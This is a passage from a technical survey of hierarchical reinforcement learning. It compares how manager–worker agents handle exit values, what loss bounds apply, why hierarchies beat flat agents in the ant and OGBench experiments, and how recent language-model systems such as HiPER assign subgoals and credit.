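Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, work out which commands the manager must keep distinct. By their definition, two target states may share a command only if the same actions are optimal for both from the worker's current state. Exits A and B need separate commands because the worker must set off in a different direction for each. Two spots in the corridor beyond B could share a command while the robot is still in the room.

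HIQL, an earlier method, learns its commands from a value function for states, and Wibault and colleagues show that this can merge targets that need different actions. If the room had a third exit, C, 5 steps away on the opposite side from B, then B and C would have the same value and could get the same command. Other methods avoid this by using the complete target state as the command, but the manager then has to distinguish between targets that require the same behaviour.

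Wibault and colleagues instead learn the commands from both levels' action values. The worker's values push apart targets that need different actions, while the manager's values encourage merging the rest. Their method outperformed the alternatives on simulated movement and manipulation tasks, and made some progress on tasks where the others failed completely. The manager's long-range values help shape the set of commands, but the worker still learns only to reach its target in as few steps as possible.

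A command that only names the exit is sometimes not precise enough. If the robot could drain its battery by rushing to exit B, the manager might need a command such as "leave by B with the battery at least half full". Each added detail multiplies the number of commands.

### Telling the worker what each exit is worth

Designers can also keep the single command and give the worker a value for each exit. If the worker receives −10 for ending at A and −4 for ending at B, its totals are −3 − 10 = −13 for A and −5 − 4 = −9 for B, so it leaves by B. Dietterich shows that, in general, pseudo-rewards equal to the true values of the end states make the recursively optimal policy hierarchically optimal if the worker can use all the single actions. Option-critic's learning rule includes the same kind of exit value.

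The values can be approximate. The true difference between B's value and A's is 6, but the worker will choose B whenever the difference exceeds 2, because leaving by B takes two extra steps.

Dietterich describes an algorithm by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts from guesses at the exit values, works out the best policy for each part, and uses the resulting values to improve the guesses. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the whole hierarchical problem again in each round, which can take as long as solving the flat problem. Parr (1998) proposed preparing several policies for each subtask, each trained with different exit values, so that the manager can pick one close to what is needed. Dietterich considered this too inefficient because choosing the sets of values means solving a series of large optimisation problems.

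Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, included the value of the exit in the decomposition itself. In their approach, the programmer writes a partial program that leaves some choices open, and the agent learns how to make them. The value of a choice u in state ω, which covers both the environment and the program's current position, has three parts:

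Q(ω, u) = Qr(ω, u) + Qc(ω, u) + Qe(ω, u)

Qr is the expected reward while u runs, and Qc is the expected reward from then until the current subroutine ends. These correspond to V and C in MAXQ. Qe is the expected reward after the subroutine ends. For the first step in the two-exit room, the numbers are:

| First step | Qr | Qc | Qe | Without Qe | With Qe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards A | −1 | −2 | −10 | −3 | −13 |
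| Towards B | −1 | −4 | −4 | −5 | −9 |

A worker that maximises the sum of all three parts contributes to a hierarchically optimal policy. Andre and Russell also showed that subroutines could ignore some irrelevant details of the state without losing this guarantee. On two variants of the taxi task, their agents learned better policies faster and transferred skills from one problem to another.

Qe is often hard to learn because it covers everything that happens after the subroutine. For a taxi that keeps serving passengers, the exit value of one short drive includes the fares of all future passengers. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, found a way to avoid learning it directly. The worker learns only how likely each choice is to lead to each exit state. When the manager calls the worker, it passes down its own values for those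 states, and the worker calculates

Qe(ω, u) = Σ P(ω′ | ω, u) · V(ω′)

where the sum runs over the exit states ω′. In the two-exit room, the manager would pass down "A: −10, B: −4" along with the command.

Suppose building work lengthens the route from B to the target from 4 steps to 9, so that leaving by B now takes 14 steps in total. A worker that had learned Qe itself would have to relearn it. Under Marthi and colleagues' scheme, the manager passes down −9 for B, and the worker switches to A without any new training. The worker's objective now covers the whole journey, although the worker predicts only as far as the door and relies on the manager's prediction for the rest.

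A worker can safely leave out Qe when its choices don't affect the state in which its subtask ends. If the room had only exit A, Qe would be −10 for every action, and adding the same number to every option doesn't change which is best. The taxi's navigation subtask meets this condition because it always ends with the taxi at its destination and everything else unchanged. If the taxi uses fuel, the subtask no longer meets the condition, because different routes leave different amounts in the tank.

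Marthi and colleagues also allow partial simplifications, in which the worker needs the values of only those things that matter to the manager and that the worker can influence. If traffic affects future tolls but the worker can't affect the traffic, the manager can leave out the tolls. If the traffic changes at every step, however, a slow worker hands the taxi back in different traffic, so the exit values must account for the time. If the taxi can fall off a cliff and end the episode, the worker needs to know how much future income it is risking.

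The comparison used a taxi task with a 6-by-6 grid, two passengers and 15,552 states. The learner that ignored exit values learned a slightly worse policy because it too readily took generous passengers to remote places, far from the next job. The learner that received exit values from its manager did slightly better than one that learned Qe directly.

### How large the loss can be

Without further assumptions, the loss has no limit. If the target were 1,000 steps beyond exit A, a worker told only to leave the room would still leave by A. Dietterich describes a worse case, in which two neighbouring rooms each have a subtask that ends when the robot leaves the room. From most squares the shortest way to finish is through a door, so the robot can go back and forth forever without reaching the goal.

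Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound for problems that divide into regions connected by exits. They call a list of values for a region's exits an exit profile. For each region, the system computes one worker policy for each of several exit profiles, and the manager then chooses among these policies. Let Δ be the most that the best of them can fall short of an ideal worker, whatever the true values of the exits. The loss on the whole task is then at most

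Δ · |E|

where |E| is the total number of exit states. The result assumes that the planner knows how the environment works and how it divides into regions. It also assumes that an optimal policy never returns to the same state, and it relies on a further technical condition.

If the prepared profiles always include one in which every exit value is within ε of the truth, Δ is at most 2ε. The two-exit room shows why the loss can be twice the error. Suppose the profile has −8 for A instead of −10, and −6 for B instead of −4, so that ε is 2. Both routes then appear to take 11 steps, and a worker that chooses A loses 4 steps, which is 2ε.

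Covering every possible profile this closely can take very many policies. If exit values range from 0 to 20 and ε is 2, a region with two exits needs up to 10² = 100 profiles, and one with five exits needs up to 10⁵ = 100,000. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend this approach only for regions with very few exits, such as three.

Wen and colleagues also prove that the loss is zero if the worker's policy and starting point fully determine which exit it reaches. One profile per exit is then enough, with a large bonus for that exit and nothing for the others. This is the same as naming the exit and restores the 9-step route in the example. But the worker must still learn from any task reward inside the region. If the room contained treasure, a worker rewarded only for reaching exit B could walk past it, whereas their worker would collect it on the way when that was worthwhile.

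When actions have random outcomes, a worker may need to know more than which exit to use. Suppose exit B is 4 steps from the target and exit A is 10. The direct route to B takes 5 steps, but on one attempt in ten the robot slips and leaves by A instead. A safer route takes 6 steps and always reaches B. The direct route gives an average journey of 5 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.6 steps, compared with 10 for the safe route. If A were 20 steps from the target, the direct route would average 10.6 steps, and the safe one would be better. A worker told only to "leave by B" can't know which route to choose, because the answer depends on how far A is from the target.

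Wen and colleagues' analysis of learning shows that, in return, the agent can have a smaller bound on its losses during learning. Its bound depends on M√K, where M is the number of states in the largest region and K is the number of different kinds of region, while the flat agent's bound depends on the total number of states. For a building with 100 identical rooms of 25 squares and four exits each, these figures are 29 and 2,500. However, the total loss from learning grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, while the loss from badly chosen exits grows in direct proportion to that number. A robot that keeps leaving by A wastes 4 steps on every journey, or 4,000 over 1,000 journeys, however well it has learned.

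*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* bounds a different loss, the one that comes from a limited set of subgoals. Compared with an ideal manager that can order any behaviour lasting c steps, the agent loses at most

[2γ / (1 − γᶜ)] · R · w · ε

Here R is the largest possible reward, ε is the largest weighted mismatch between a behaviour and its closest available subgoal, and w is the sum of the weights, about 100 for γ = 0.99. The theorem assumes that rewards depend only on the state and that the worker optimises its subgoal perfectly, so it doesn't cover losses from imperfect training.

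If "leave the room" is the only subgoal, the manager cannot direct the worker to exit B. The mismatch in the final state is at its maximum, and the bound far exceeds any possible loss. Giving each exit its own subgoal removes the loss in this example, but the theorem still wouldn't guarantee that result, because it requires a matching subgoal for every behaviour, including walking in circles.

The paper also gives a simple case in which nothing is lost. The manager sets a new subgoal at every step and can obtain any action by choosing the right subgoal. But the manager then makes every decision, and the worker only translates subgoals into actions.

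### When the workers are still learning

A worker that is almost optimal for its subgoal can still badly harm performance on the whole task. Suppose exits A and B were both 5 steps away. A worker told to leave the room would have no reason to prefer either, but the whole journey would take 15 steps through A and 9 through B. MAXQ breaks such ties in a fixed order so that learning converges to a single policy, but the order is arbitrary and could favour A.

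Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, rule out this problem with two conditions. A worker that falls slightly short of its best possible local reward must end in each state with nearly the same probability as an optimal worker, and it must collect nearly the same task reward on the way. The first condition limits the total difference in end-state probabilities to twice the worker's shortfall. Rewarding a worker for leaving by a named exit can meet this condition. Suppose a worker receives 1 for leaving by exit B and 0 for leaving by exit A, and an optimal worker always leaves by B. A worker that leaves by B 95 per cent of the time has a shortfall of 0.05. Its probability of leaving by B is 0.05 too low and its probability of leaving by A is 0.05 too high, so the total difference is 0.1, which is exactly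 the limit.

Under these conditions, Jonsson and colleagues' algorithm can learn both levels at once. For tasks with a single reward at the goal, their upper bound on the number of episodes is smaller than the flat algorithm's by a factor equal to the number of high-level states, such as the rooms in a building. But the algorithm is designed to find the best result the manager can get from workers that are optimal for their own rewards, which Dietterich calls recursive optimality. A badly chosen worker reward would therefore still lead to the 13-step route. Jonsson and colleagues say researchers commonly accept a gap between the hierarchy's best policy and the best flat one, and Klissarov and colleagues likewise describe hierarchical agents as typically giving up some performance to learn from less data.

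Drappo, Robert and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how many named exits a hierarchy can afford before it loses this advantage. They assume that the agent already knows how the task divides into regions, that the only task reward comes at the goal, and that the worker can reach every exit in the time allowed. They leave the gap between the hierarchy's best policy and the best flat one out of their measure of loss, so the comparison with flat learning applies only where that gap is zero. They expect their method to beat any flat learner if the number of exits per region is below

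S / (L · m)

where S is the total number of states, L is the number of different region layouts and m is the number of states in the largest region, including its exits. For 100 rooms with 25 squares and four exits each, S is 2,500 and m is 29. If the rooms have five different layouts, the limit is about 17 exits per room, so four are easily affordable. If every room has its own layout, the limit falls below one, and the analysis no longer predicts any advantage over a flat agent.

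## Why hierarchical agents beat flat agents in experiments

Those estimates apply to agents that know in advance how a task divides into regions. HIRO didn't know this, yet it solved tasks on which a flat policy made almost no progress. The hierarchy may have helped HIRO find good behaviour, or it may have made that behaviour easier to learn and represent once found. If it only helped with finding, a flat agent could take over the finished skill without needing a separate manager and worker. Experiments in 2019 suggested that the benefit came mostly from better exploration. In later experiments, agents learned from fixed datasets without exploring, and hierarchies still did much better than flat agents on some tasks.

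### Four hypotheses about the ant

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Ofir Nachum, one of HIRO's designers, and colleagues tested four common hypotheses about why hierarchy helps. Two are about training. One is that a manager makes fewer decisions, so rewards reach its early ones sooner. The other is that its commands are easier to evaluate than individual actions, because a command to move two metres left is more closely related to future reward than a torque at one joint.

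The other two explanations are about exploration. A random subgoal sends the agent the same way for several steps, which takes it further than changing direction at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps of one unit along a line, each at random to the left or right. It typically ends up about √100 = 10 units from the start. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, the typical distance is 10 × √10, or about 32 units. Random subgoals may also help because they send the ant to different places, while random torques mostly make it twitch.

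The researchers used four tasks with the simulated ant. Ant Maze, with its U-shaped corridor, and Ant Push, with its movable block, came from the HIRO experiments. In Ant Block, the ant must push a small block to a target, and Ant Block Maze sets the same task in a maze. To keep the comparison simple, every subgoal was a horizontal position relative to the ant. As in the HIRO experiments, hierarchical agents did well within 10 million steps, while flat agents made little progress, even with multi-step rewards, which add up several recorded rewards before bootstrapping.

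### Changing the two intervals separately

HIRO's ten-step interval sets both how many steps each piece of the manager's training experience covers and how long the ant pursues one subgoal while it collects experience. The researchers altered HIRO so that they could change the two separately.

On Ant Maze and Ant Push, the manager had to train on stretches longer than one step to solve the task properly. Lengthening them further brought no consistent benefit. Pursuing each subgoal for longer during exploration tended to help on every task except Ant Maze, where it made no difference. But even with a new subgoal at every step, HIRO often made some progress where flat agents made almost none, so these longer time spans couldn't explain most of the gap between HIRO and flat agents.

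### A flat agent that learns from a hierarchy's experience

To separate exploration from training, the researchers trained a flat "shadow" agent, which had no subgoals and chose torques directly, alongside HIRO. Each agent acted in its own copy of the task and stored its own experience. HIRO trained as usual, while the shadow agent drew 70 per cent of its training data from its own experience and 30 per cent from HIRO's, a ratio the researchers had tuned. The shadow agent could learn from HIRO's experience where the rewards were, so it didn't have to find them alone. If subgoals made learning easier in some way other than by improving exploration, the shadow agent should still have fallen behind.

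A flat agent did about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze, provided it used multi-step rewards. Summing three rewards worked best. The researchers concluded that learning in terms of subgoals had a negligible effect on training, and that longer training stretches helped only because they provide multi-step rewards, which a flat agent can also use.

On these tasks, the hierarchy helped to find the behaviour but wasn't needed to represent it. This doesn't extend to every long task. The shadow agent learned partly from an agent that was already succeeding, so it had examples of the whole behaviour and didn't need to assemble it from parts. The shadow agent also doesn't separate long-range competence from action, because it learns its torques from the task reward, unlike HIRO's worker.

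### Exploring without a manager

If exploration was the main benefit, a flat agent with better exploration should do as well as HIRO. The researchers tried two schemes.

Explore & Exploit trains one flat policy on the task reward and another to reach goals. The goals come from a random process that drifts gradually, so no manager has to learn which goals are useful. Every few steps, the system randomly gives control to either the goal-reaching policy (20 per cent probability) or the task policy (80 per cent). Both policies learn from all of the agent's experience.

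Switching Ensemble trains five flat policies on the task reward and every few steps picks one at random to act. The policies behave differently, so following one for a few steps produces varied but consistent movement.

Each scheme matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Holding a policy for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step.

| Task | Manager trains on longer stretches | Ant pursues each subgoal for longer | Flat shadow agent | Explore & Exploit | Switching Ensemble |
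|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | Crucial | No effect | Slightly below HIRO | Similar to HIRO | Similar to HIRO |
| Ant Push | Crucial | Some benefit | Similar to HIRO | Similar to HIRO | Below HIRO |
| Ant Block | No clear pattern | Some benefit | Similar to HIRO | Similar to HIRO | Similar to HIRO |
| Ant Block Maze | No clear pattern | Some benefit | Similar to HIRO | Below HIRO | Similar to HIRO |

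The two schemes each failed on a different task, so neither fully replaces the hierarchy. Still, each task had at least one flat solution.

The researchers also tested modularity by merging HIRO's manager and worker into one network with two outputs, and performance fell. Merging the policies in the two flat schemes also hurt performance, especially in Explore & Exploit. Keeping different jobs in separate networks therefore helps even without a manager and worker, since both policies in Explore & Exploit choose individual actions and neither sets goals for the other.

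Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) had already identified exploration as a main benefit of options. They attributed most of the remaining benefit to experience replay, the reuse of stored experience, which flat agents can also do. Nachum and his colleagues cautioned that they had tested only a few hierarchical designs, all with a fixed interval between commands, on a narrow set of tasks. They also hadn't tested transfer, where a worker's skill might be useful for a new task.

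### Results without exploration

Offline reinforcement learning offers a cleaner test because agents learn only from a fixed set of recordings. Park and colleagues, whose combination-lock experiment showed how errors accumulate in value estimates, also ran a much larger comparison on OGBench, a collection of simulated robot tasks in which an agent must reach a given goal. They recorded up to a billion steps for each of four of the hardest tasks. In one, a robot arm rearranges eight cubes. In two others, it solves a puzzle of 20 or 24 buttons in which pressing one button also changes its neighbours. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze.

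The comparison tests the two proposed remedies separately and together. The first is multi-step rewards, which shorten the chain of value estimates. The second is a policy divided between a manager and a worker, in which the worker has to learn only how to reach a state 25 or 50 steps away.

Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, does both. Its manager learns from the recordings which states tend to follow 25 or 50 steps later, proposes 32 of them as subgoals, and picks the one with the highest estimated value for reaching the final goal. The worker receives the current state and the chosen subgoal, and learns without any reward by imitating the recorded actions that led to such subgoals.

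In a variant called double SHARSA, the worker also has a value function for reaching its subgoal and uses it to pick the best of 32 possible actions. Its discount factor is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of steps to the subgoal. With n = 50 this is 0.98, so the worker's effective horizon is 50 steps, as long as its subgoal. HIRO's worker had a horizon ten times as long as its subgoals. Double SHARSA's worker receives neither the final goal nor any reward for reaching it.

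The table gives average success rates in per cent. The figures for the cubes and puzzles come from a billion recorded steps, and those for the humanoid maze from 100 million.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Humanoid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Manager–worker imitation | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| Flat, one-step rewards | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| Flat, multi-step rewards | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
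| HIQL | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
| SHARSA | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The two imitation methods provide the clearest evidence that hierarchy helps with more than exploration. Neither uses rewards or value estimates, so better credit assignment (working out which actions led to a reward) can't explain the difference between them either. Dividing the policy raised average success on the cubes from 0 to 27 per cent, but the rate varied widely across the five test goals (84, 18, 29, 0 and 4 per cent).

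On the 20-button puzzle, by contrast, most of the improvement came from multi-step rewards, which raised a flat learner's success rate from 16 to 71 per cent. Splitting the policy into levels without shortening the chain of value updates helped little. SHARSA did both and reached 96 per cent, though it also differs from the flat learner in how it learns values and chooses actions.

The humanoid maze is the exception, a long task on which the flat learner with multi-step rewards beat every hierarchical method. It kept its lead over SHARSA with a billion recorded steps, succeeding on 81 to 94 per cent of attempts at four of the five test goals, compared with 33 to 42 per cent for SHARSA.

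Park and colleagues also tried to improve the one-step flat learner with larger networks, different architectures, longer training and other changes. In general, none of these worked as well as shortening the horizon, even with networks of 591 million parameters. The same flat methods generally did well on versions of the tasks with two cubes or 16 buttons, so the recordings didn't cause the failures. More data didn't always help the hierarchies either. SHARSA's success rate on the cubes fell from 36 to 21 per cent as the dataset grew from 100 million to a billion steps.

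These results seem to conflict with the shadow-agent experiment, where a flat policy learned what the hierarchy had learned. The training data probably explain part of the difference. The shadow agent learned from HIRO's attempts at the same task, many of them successful. Park and colleagues' recordings came from scripts that moved random cubes, pressed random buttons or walked to random places, without regard to the test goals. An agent learning from these recordings had to combine short pieces of behaviour into a long solution that it might never have seen whole. A manager may therefore be more useful for assembling a new solution than for storing a known one.

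### Turning a hierarchy into a flat policy

Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, looked for the source of this offline advantage and then tried to reproduce it in a flat policy. They started from HIQL, which trains one value function with one-step bootstrapping and derives both a manager and a worker from it. HIQL easily beat flat methods on long mazes, and neither exploration nor multi-step rewards could explain its advantage.

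Hierarchical agents do better partly because the value of a distant goal hardly changes from one action to the next. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and reaching the goal is worth 1. If the goal is 500 steps away, an action that brings the agent one step closer is worth only 0.00013 more than one that takes it a step further away, and a small error in the value function can hide that difference. For a worker whose subgoal is ten steps away, the difference is 0.018, about 140 times as large. The manager's comparison is also easier than a flat policy's, because a subgoal that brings the agent ten steps closer to the distant goal is worth 0.0013 more than one that takes it ten steps further away.

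Zhou and Kao tested this explanation by using a manager's subgoals only to judge which actions were good, then training a flat policy on those judgements. This raised success on a large ant maze from 16 to 55 per cent, but HIQL reached 90 per cent, so something else had to explain the remaining gap.

Researchers traced the hierarchical agent's advantage to its training examples. In a recording of an ant wandering through a maze, most actions are reasonable ways of getting to where the ant was a few steps later, but few are good ways of reaching a distant corner. HIQL's worker trains only on goals that are nearby states from the same recording, so it gets far more good examples than a flat policy that trains on distant goals.

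Their method, Subgoal Advantage-Weighted Policy Bootstrapping (SAW), trains a worker on nearby subgoals in the same way and then uses it as a teacher. For a recorded state s and a distant goal g, it takes a state w from slightly later in the recording. The flat policy receives s and g, and training moves its choice of action towards what the worker would do to reach w. The strength of this push is proportional to

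exp(β · [V(w, g) − V(s, g)])

where V(s, g) is the value of state s for reaching g, and β is a setting. The difference in brackets measures how much progress w represents. With β = 3, a subgoal that raises the value by 0.5 counts about 20 times as much as one that lowers it by 0.5. The flat policy therefore mainly copies the worker's behaviour towards useful subgoals, and no manager has to learn to generate them. After training, the flat policy acts alone.

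Zhou and Kao tested SAW on 20 standard OGBench datasets, which are far smaller than Park and colleagues' largest. In a giant ant maze, it succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts, against 65 per cent for HIQL and at most 16 per cent for other flat methods. In a giant humanoid maze, where some tasks take up to 3,000 steps, SAW reached 35 per cent and HIQL 12. HIQL was slightly ahead in the smaller "large" humanoid maze, with 49 per cent against 46. When the agents worked from images of the giant ant maze, both did badly, at 10 and 6 per cent, while a flat method that doesn't bootstrap its value estimates reached 47.

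Like the shadow agent, SAW shows that a flat policy can acquire long-range skill with help from a hierarchy. The help comes from a worker trained on short stretches, and no agent has to solve the whole task first. But the finished policy receives the distant goal at every step, which HIQL's worker never does. A developer who flattened a hierarchy this way would keep its competence but would no longer have a worker that acts without information about the overall task.

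### Shorter chains with and without a manager

The accumulation of value errors also has both hierarchical and flat remedies. Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, compares them by counting how many bootstrapped estimates an agent must chain together over a task of T steps. A flat learner needs T. If it chooses actions in fixed sequences, or chunks, of k steps, it needs T/k. A manager that sets a subgoal every c steps needs T/c, and its worker needs another c to learn how to reach each subgoal. If the worker uses chunks too, the total is

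T/c + c/k

For a task of 2,000 steps, the flat learner needs 2,000 links, or 400 with five-step chunks. A hierarchy with 50-step subgoals needs 40 links for the manager and 50 for the worker, or 90 in total. With 100-step subgoals and a worker that uses five-step chunks, each level needs 20 links, or 40 in total.

The count assumes that each link adds a limited error, and it leaves out how the two levels affect each other during learning. It also doesn't explain HIQL's success, because HIQL's single value function learns one step at a time, so its chain is as long as a flat learner's. Jawaid's combined method, HiQC, had the best overall score among the methods compared on nine OGBench tasks. Its largest gains were on long navigation tasks, such as the giant humanoid maze.

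Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten the chain much further without a manager. Their method, DCRL, splits a recording in half again and again until each piece is one step long. It learns the values of the short pieces first and combines them:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) · V(w, g)

where w is the midpoint between s and g. With γ = 0.99, each half of a 16-step recording is worth 0.99⁸, or 0.923, and their product is 0.851, which is 0.99¹⁶. A recording of 1,024 steps needs only ten rounds of combining, while one-step bootstrapping may need a chain of about a thousand links.

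These values describe the route in the recording, which may not be the shortest. DCRL therefore also trains the same value function with multi-step bootstrapping towards goals from other recordings, so it can join parts of different routes. This ability is called stitching, and OGBench has separate tasks for it. Developers of new hierarchical methods still use these tasks, for example in *Efficient Hierarchical Implicit Flow Q-learning for Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

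On the five hardest long tasks in OGBench, DCRL raised the best previous average score from 55 to 64, beating every flat and hierarchical method in the comparison. In DCRL, Jeon and Lee still use intermediate states as subgoals, but only to organise how the agent learns values. Their average covers a different set of tasks from Jawaid's, so the two scores don't show which method is better. The results do show that the lead has moved between hierarchical and flat methods within a few months, and that better credit assignment doesn't require a manager.

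### Testing for a benefit of separation itself

A hierarchical agent's higher score can come from better exploration, better credit assignment or easier training examples, and flat agents have now benefited from all of these. An advantage would count as a benefit of separation itself only if it remained after a flat agent of similar network size had received the same experience, the same value training and the same practice on nearby subgoals. None of the experiments controlled for all of these factors at once. The shadow-agent experiment controlled for much of the experience, adding multi-step rewards controlled for part of the value training, and SAW equalised much of the practice on subgoals.

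Klissarov and colleagues list two further benefits that depend more directly on keeping the parts separate. One is transfer, because an agent can reuse the solution to a subtask without regard to its inner workings. The other is interpretability, because a person can follow and correct a robot that issues itself commands such as "reach the stairs" more easily than one that only outputs forces at its joints. This second benefit requires that the commands have a stable meaning and that the worker carries them out.

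A test of transfer could compare a trained hierarchy with a flat policy distilled from it that performs equally well. Researchers would change the task, then retrain only the hierarchy's manager, keeping its worker frozen, and retrain the whole flat policy on the same amount of new data. If the hierarchy recovered faster, separation would explain at least part of its advantage. The test would also have to count the training needed to learn the hierarchy in the first place, which may be worthwhile only over many tasks, as Klissarov and colleagues point out.

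Success rates can measure how keeping the task reward and the final goal from the worker affects performance, but not whether the worker's cognition is myopic. On the 20-button puzzle, double SHARSA's success rate was 27 percentage points higher than that of the flat learner that used multi-step rewards, but in the humanoid maze it was 23 points lower.

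## Managers and workers built from language models

In Double SHARSA, the worker did not receive the final goal or its reward. In 2025 and 2026, researchers rebuilt the manager–worker design with language models. Some dropped this restriction and trained the worker on the whole task, while others left the worker untrained or trained it on something else.

The subgoal in these systems is usually a line of text, such as "clean the cup". A language model has already learned roughly what such a phrase means, whereas the workers in Dayan and Hinton's maze had to learn every command from scratch. But text makes it harder to reward a worker for obeying. HIRO calculated its worker's reward from the distance between two positions, and no similar formula measures how close a worker is to completing "clean the cup".

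### What trains the worker, and whose weights it uses

Language-model hierarchies differ in what the worker learns from and whether the manager and worker share weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model for both jobs and trains it on the task reward. Moonshot AI trained only the manager of its "agent swarm", according to its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). HERAKLES pairs a language model with a small, fast worker network. In Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot (2025), the worker imitates human demonstrations.

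Two further systems fit the definition only loosely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes a new language model call for every move of a puzzle and has no learned manager. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose manager directs the worker by changing its internal activity.

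| System | What the worker learns from | Worker's network | Length of one command |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | Task reward | Same as the manager's | As many turns as the model chooses |
| Kimi K2.5 swarm | Nothing while the manager trains | Frozen earlier version of the model | Up to 100 steps in two benchmarks |
| HERAKLES | Goals the agent has mastered | Separate and small | Grows as the worker gains skills |
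| Hi Robot | Human demonstrations | Separate | One short movement |
| Million-step puzzle solver | No training for the puzzle | Ready-made language model | One move |
| Kobayashi and colleagues' system | Predicting experts' next actions | Frozen, with the manager attached inside | Until the manager switches |

### One model that writes the subgoal and the action

Peng and colleagues noticed that when flat language-model agents succeed at long tasks, their actions fall into stages, each with its own purpose. To "clean some cup and put it in cabinet", an agent finds a cup, cleans it and puts it away. Flat agents have no explicit record of these stages and may abandon one halfway, for example by heading for the cabinet before picking up a cup.

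HiPER, released in February 2026, makes the stages explicit. At every turn, the model reads the current situation and its previous subgoal, then writes a decision (KEEP or SWITCH), a subgoal, and an action in the environment, in that order. It copies the previous subgoal after KEEP and writes a new one after SWITCH.

Training has to work out how much each of these contributed to the final result. HiPER learns two value functions for this, and both estimate the task reward still to come. V_high(s) applies when the model is about to choose a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o) applies when it is pursuing subgoal o. The basic credit for each part of the output is:

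Action: r + γ · V_next − V_low(s, o)

Subgoal: R + γᵏ · V_high(s′) − V_high(s)

Decision: (q − β) · [V_high(s) − V_low(s, o)]

In the first formula, r is the reward for the action. V_next is the low-level value of the next state if the subgoal continues, and the high-level value if a new subgoal begins there. In the second, R is the discounted reward from the k turns the subgoal lasted, and s′ is the state in which the next subgoal begins. In the third, o is the previous subgoal, q is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP, and β is the probability the model assigned to SWITCH. The full estimates for actions and subgoals add later terms of the same kind, with decreasing weights.

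Suppose γ is 0.95 and the model has spent five turns on "clean the cup" without any reward. V_high was 0.5 when it chose the subgoal and is 0.8 now that the cup is clean. The subgoal's credit is 0.95⁵ × 0.8 − 0.5, or about 0.12. If V_low was 0.7 just before the last action, that action's credit is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.06. Now suppose keeping the subgoal is worth only 0.5 and the model gives SWITCH a probability of 0.4. SWITCH then gets a credit of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and KEEP gets −0.4 × 0.3 = −0.12, so training on either choice makes the model more likely to switch in this state.

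In HiPER, the last action under a subgoal gets credit for the value of the whole remaining task, which is the exit value that the worker in the two-exit room lacked. This protects HiPER from workers that finish a subgoal in a way that spoils the next one. It also makes HiPER's worker as far-sighted as a flat agent with the same discount factor. The worker gets no reward for completing a subgoal in itself, and it gains by departing from a subgoal whenever this improves the prospects of the task. Under Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, by contrast, the worker is rewarded for completing its subgoal even when this doesn't help the overall task.

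### What HiPER gained from writing subgoals down

Peng and colleagues tested HiPER on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Using a model with 7 billion parameters, HiPER succeeded on 97.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3 per cent of WebShop tasks. The best flat method, GiGPO, reached 90.8 and 75.2 per cent. The difference was larger on ALFWorld tasks that involve fetching two objects, where HiPER reached 95.5 per cent and GiGPO 79.2 per cent.

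The researchers also gave the flat methods HiPER's prompt, so these agents wrote subgoals but still learned from ordinary credit estimates. The table shows ALFWorld success rates in per cent for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| PPO | 68.2 | 81.3 |
| GRPO | 71.1 | 69.8 |
| GiGPO | 86.7 | 91.1 |
| HiPER | – | 95.3 |

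HiPER extends PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, so the PPO row gives the cleanest comparison. HiPER scores 27 points higher than PPO with an ordinary prompt. About 13 of those points come from writing subgoals down and 14 from the new way of assigning credit. Writing subgoals down doesn't help by itself, since the untrained model did worse with the longer subgoal format and GRPO gained nothing from it.

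### Subgoals that last one turn

In the original experiments, HiPER switched subgoals often early in training and then learned to keep them for several turns. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* when they ran the released program on a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. At the end of training, on 55 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 60 per cent in WebShop, the agent replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. Such a subgoal is little more than a note the model writes before acting, so the agent is nearly flat. Option-critic's learned options had collapsed similarly.

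The opposite fault, keeping a subgoal too long, was less common. On 15 per cent of turns in ALFWorld and 11 per cent in WebShop, the model kept a subgoal that had already lasted at least eight turns.

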